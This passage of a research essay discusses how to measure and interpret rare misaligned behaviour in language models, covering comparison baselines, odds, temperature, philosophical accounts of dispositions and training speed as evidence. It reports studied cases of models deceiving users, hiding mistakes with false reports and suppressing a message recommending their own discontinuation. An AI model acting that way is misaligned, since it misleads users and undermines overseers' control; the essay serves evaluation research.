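| The reasons in the output lead to the act | Depends on the outputs | Depends on the outputs |

Counting any nonzero probability of a behavior as a tendency is useless in practice. Softmax gives every output a positive probability, so every model would have every tendency, including a tendency to write gibberish.

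For safety planning, it makes sense to set the threshold at behaviors that would appear in expected use, because the harm depends on the number of cases. But this threshold is an odd way to define a tendency, because it depends on how much the model is used. A one-in-a-million behavior would appear about once in three years at a thousand queries a day, and about once a day at a million. Under this definition, the model would acquire a tendency because its traffic grew, even if its weights stayed the same.

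### Comparison models

A comparison model should have no particular reason to show the trait. Domingues and colleagues use the model before fine-tuning and subtract its rate from the fine-tuned model's rate. This also removes the judge's false positives if the judge makes them equally often on both models. When a behavior is very rare, false positives can outnumber real instances.

The sample sizes in the table assume that the comparison model's rate is half as high. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two small rates p₁ and p₂, the number of samples needed from each model is about

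7.85 · (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

Subtracting one rate from another is a poor way to compare them when both are small. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but it multiplies the odds by about a thousand. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends comparing odds instead. On that scale, going from 1% to 2% is about the same change as going from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

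A suitable comparison is harder to find for an ordinary model than for a fine-tuned one. An earlier checkpoint of the same model was trained on the same human text, which contains many lies and stories about scheming machines. A model trained without such text would be a better comparison, but training one is expensive.

Rates also drift when training isn't meant to change them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how likely models were to name particular animals during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference. Some probabilities rose and others fell, and those that started higher fluctuated more. A researcher would therefore want to compare a rate with several neutral training runs rather than a single comparison model, and to see it fall clearly outside their spread.

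### Different wordings and settings

A low rate on one wording is weak evidence of a low rate in general, since a plain paraphrase can raise it by orders of magnitude, as Angell and colleagues found. Järviniemi and colleagues go further and ask what makes a rate change. They built 11 simulated work settings in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one of them, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently. Six were strategic, such as whether the model faced replacement, and six were not, such as the amount of irrelevant text. They then fitted

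P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂))

where b is a baseline for the model and setting, and each c is the effect of one feature. When the probability is small, this is close to exp(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂), so each feature multiplies the rate by a constant.

Researchers study how a rate changes across conditions because a single rate can have several explanations. A model that resists shutdown may have a general tendency toward self-preservation, or the researchers may have found a prompt that could make it do almost anything. Self-preservation becomes more plausible if the same model interferes with people's plans much more often when threatened. Across 23 models, strategic and non-strategic features explained the behavior about equally well, which is at best mixed support for a strategic tendency.

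The study used more than 600,000 samples. At a rate of one in a thousand, that many samples would contain about 600 cases to analyze. At one in a million, they would more likely than not contain none.

Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no cases in their first versions, so they changed the settings until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a true rate of one in a thousand, and a researcher draws 1,000 samples from each. The prompt with the most cases will probably show about five. If the researcher then rewords that prompt, the rate will seem to fall by a factor of five, although the wording made no difference. Drawing fresh samples from the original prompt avoids this mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk by tuning their settings on randomly chosen combinations of features and models.

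### Reasons that lead to the act

Some rare outputs contain an explanation, such as a plan to hide a mistake followed by a false report. These outputs are not necessarily stronger evidence of a tendency than a false report on its own. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so after a single unlikely sentence about hiding a mistake, a false report could follow simply because that is how such a text would continue.

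Resampling can show how a misaligned act is connected to the reason the model states for it. The researcher cuts the output off after the stated reason and has the model write many new endings. Suppose the reason appears in one output in 500,000, and the act follows it half the time. The act then occurs by this route in about one output in a million, mainly because the reason is rare. If the act hardly ever follows the reason, the reason was probably incidental.

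This standard does not measure frequency, and a well-constructed story about a scheming AI would also meet it. The standard helps identify what kind of behavior has been found, but the motive may remain unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues call the acts they study "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values differ from people's, and their observations often allow other explanations.

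### What philosophers say about dispositions

Philosophers have a similar problem with dispositions such as fragility. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks, so its fragility has to do with what it would do. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, states the simplest version of this idea, the simple conditional analysis. A thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if, and only if, it would give that response on receiving the stimulus. Lewis considers the analysis refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample:

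- A fink changes the disposition just as the stimulus arrives. A dead electrical wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is still dead.
- A mask blocks the response. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile.
- A mimic produces the response from outside. A styrofoam dish isn't disposed to break when struck, but it would break if someone nearby hated the sound so much that they tore it apart.

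Language models have rough equivalents of masks and mimics. A filter that blocks bad outputs masks whatever the model is disposed to write. An instruction to play a villain works more like a mimic, because the resulting deception comes largely from the instruction.

The simple analysis would also rule out both test cases. If a model deceives users in one answer out of a thousand, the claim that it would deceive a user who asked it a question is false. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* argues that this analysis is too strict, because a thing can have a disposition that it might not display when the stimulus comes.

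Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) raises further problems and offers an alternative. One problem is the Achilles' heel. A sturdy concrete block might break if it landed on one particular corner at just the right angle and force, but that one case doesn't make the block fragile.

According to Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition exactly when it would give the response in a "suitable proportion" of cases, where each case is one specific way for the stimulus to occur. A fragile glass would break in many of the ways it could be dropped, and a sturdy block in hardly any. The proposal explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, which a simple yes-or-no conditional can't do.

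### Which proportion, and of what

Vetter asks what the "suitable proportion" is suitable for and finds no answer in the original proposal. The proportions in the examples vary widely. Manley and Wasserman imagine a man who is disposed to become violent in the evening and does so on about a third of evenings. Vetter suggests that a typical fragile object breaks in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. It may break in fewer than 1% of all the situations it could be in, including sitting safely in a cupboard, but it still counts as fragile because sturdier objects break in an even smaller proportion.

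A low rate therefore doesn't rule out a disposition if many of the cases gave no occasion for the behavior. Suppose one conversation in a thousand gives a model a chance to finish its task by deceiving the user, and models never deceive anyone otherwise. A model that deceives users in one conversation in a thousand then takes every chance it gets, so it plainly has a tendency to deceive. If the rate is one conversation in a million, the model takes only one chance in a thousand, and the most useful question is Vetter's comparative one, whether other models deceive users less often.

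A deeper difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody has a good way to weight the cases or compare infinite sets of them. This problem doesn't arise for a single prompt, because a language model assigns a probability to every output. But the model doesn't determine how much each prompt should count, so the researcher has to supply those weights. The obvious choice is how often people send each prompt.

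### Concentrated and diffuse rates

Two different models can have the same average misbehavior rate of one in a thousand. One might always misbehave on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, while the other might misbehave one time in a thousand on every prompt. If each query is a random draw from the same prompts, both models produce the same number of misaligned outputs on average and have the same chance of producing at least one in any number of queries.

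The philosopher Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking each time someone drops it. No way of dropping it guarantees that it would break, so on one reading of the proportion account it has no disposition to break. Vetter solves this by defining the cases so finely that each one includes how chance turned out. For a language model, a case would then be a prompt together with the random numbers the sampler used.

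On that definition, the concentrated and the diffuse model both misbehave in one case out of a thousand. If a case is instead a prompt, and counts only when the model is at least likely to misbehave on it, the rate is still one in a thousand for the concentrated model but zero for the diffuse one. Vetter prefers the first definition, with its finer cases, partly because the second needs two thresholds, one for the chance of misbehavior within each case and one for the proportion of cases.

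For language models, it is worth reporting two numbers that Jones and colleagues already use. Their "behavior frequency" is the share of queries whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold, so it measures concentrated misbehavior. Their "aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets one answer, so it also includes diffuse misbehavior. The two kinds of misbehavior also need different remedies, because a developer can block a single known bad prompt but can't use a prompt filter to stop a model that occasionally misbehaves on every prompt.

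A cheap test tells the two patterns apart. Take a prompt that has just produced a hit and sample it again. If θ is the rate for a prompt, the chance that the new output is also a hit is

average of θ² / average of θ

over the prompts from which the researcher drew at random. For the concentrated model this is 1, and for the diffuse model it is one in a thousand. Ten new samples would give ten hits in the first case and have a 99% chance of giving none in the second. The test works just as well at one in a million. The expensive part is finding the first hit.

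A model that gives a misaligned output every time it sees a particular prompt has a strong tendency with a narrow trigger. A uniform rate of one in a million across prompts is at most a very weak tendency, and it is also the pattern we would expect from random errors.

### How temperature changes the number

Both test cases can be the same behavior in the same model. Suppose that the behavior depends on a single choice between two tokens, an ordinary one and one that always leads to misbehavior. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T:

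| Temperature | Behavior A | Behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.7 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 370 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

At temperature 0.5, behavior A is as rare as behavior B is at temperature 1. Neither would occur with greedy decoding or with top-p sampling at 0.99. Actual rates would not match these figures exactly, because real outputs involve many choices and high temperatures also make gibberish more common.

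A rate can't be compared with any threshold unless the sampling temperature is given. For the standard based on expected use, the right temperature is the one the product uses. For claims about the model itself, temperature 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. On that view, a lower temperature would suppress misaligned outputs without removing the model's tendency to produce them.

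### Whether ease of training is evidence

Another possible sign of a tendency is that a model learns the behavior easily. If a few hundred examples turn a rare behavior into a common one, the model may already have had most of what the behavior requires. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that a model learned the identifiers of medical terms faster where it had already partly encoded the pairing of term and identifier.

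In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for producing a particular movie quote, and directly varied how often the models produced it beforehand. Models first trained to produce the quote more often learned quickly, while models first trained to avoid it never learned. Among unmodified models, one with a starting rate of about 3.5% learned after a delay, and a smaller model with a starting rate of about 0.5% did not learn.

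Much of that effect comes from the training method, because a model can't be rewarded for an output it never samples. When the researchers also rewarded partial matches, training could succeed even for behaviors that were almost absent at the start. Fine-tuning on collected hits avoids this problem entirely because it supplies the examples.

The speed of learning depends on more than the starting rate. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) compared eight pairs of copies of a small model. Both copies in a pair received the same rewards in a simple game, but the rewards depended on only one copy's answers. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair. On two of the task's four targets it learned faster despite starting behind, so the starting rate can't be inferred from the speed of learning alone. The form of the data also matters. In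 *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that presenting the same harmful content as code instead of advice reduced the resulting misalignment by 52.5% on average.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more exact way to tell whether training brings out an ability or teaches a new one. They add up the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example, then subtract the loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The result measures how much information about the task the model absorbed. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training.

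This measure gives a reason for caution when applied to hits. The original model's loss on each hit is −log p(S) higher than that of a model that had learned the posterior perfectly. This gap is 6.9 nats at a rate of one in a thousand and 13.8 at one in a million. If training closed the gap after the equivalent of 20 examples, the model would have learned about 138 nats at the first rate and 276 at the second. The second behavior is a thousand times rarer, but the gap is only twice as large, so we should expect training to be easy at either rate.

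### The missing control

If a model learned deception more easily than an unrelated trait that started out just as rare, that would be evidence of a tendency to deceive. To test this, a researcher can train two copies of the model on equally many examples, one of deception and the other of the unrelated trait. The control is like the one for checking a filter, except that here the researcher compares how fast the two copies learn.

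The two sets of examples should also match in prompts, format and length, and in how concentrated the hits are. If the judge wrongly accepted many outputs for one trait, the true starting rates would no longer match. The researcher would then measure the odds of both behaviors on new prompts after every few training steps, and compare them with the odds in a copy trained on neutral data to allow for drift.

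Comparing deception with one unrelated trait isn't enough, because some traits are easier to learn than others. Mentioning goblins takes one word, while deception can span a whole answer. Some of the control traits should be harmless but as complex as deception, such as steering every conversation toward gardening. With 19 control traits, deception would have a one-in-20 chance of being the fastest to learn if nothing set it apart from the others.

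At a starting rate of one in a thousand, collecting 500 examples of each trait takes about 500,000 draws, and the same draws can supply examples of every trait. At one in a million, it takes about 500 million draws. A small research group could manage 500,000.

Nobody appears to have published this control. Clay and colleagues varied the starting rate of one behavior, which is a different comparison. Xun and colleagues fine-tuned a model on several traits with known rates, but they tested how well each method reproduced the model's own hits, not which traits the model learned fastest. Without the control, if a model quickly learns to deceive from its own rare deceptions, that is weak evidence that it had a tendency to deceive, because it might have learned about goblins just as fast.
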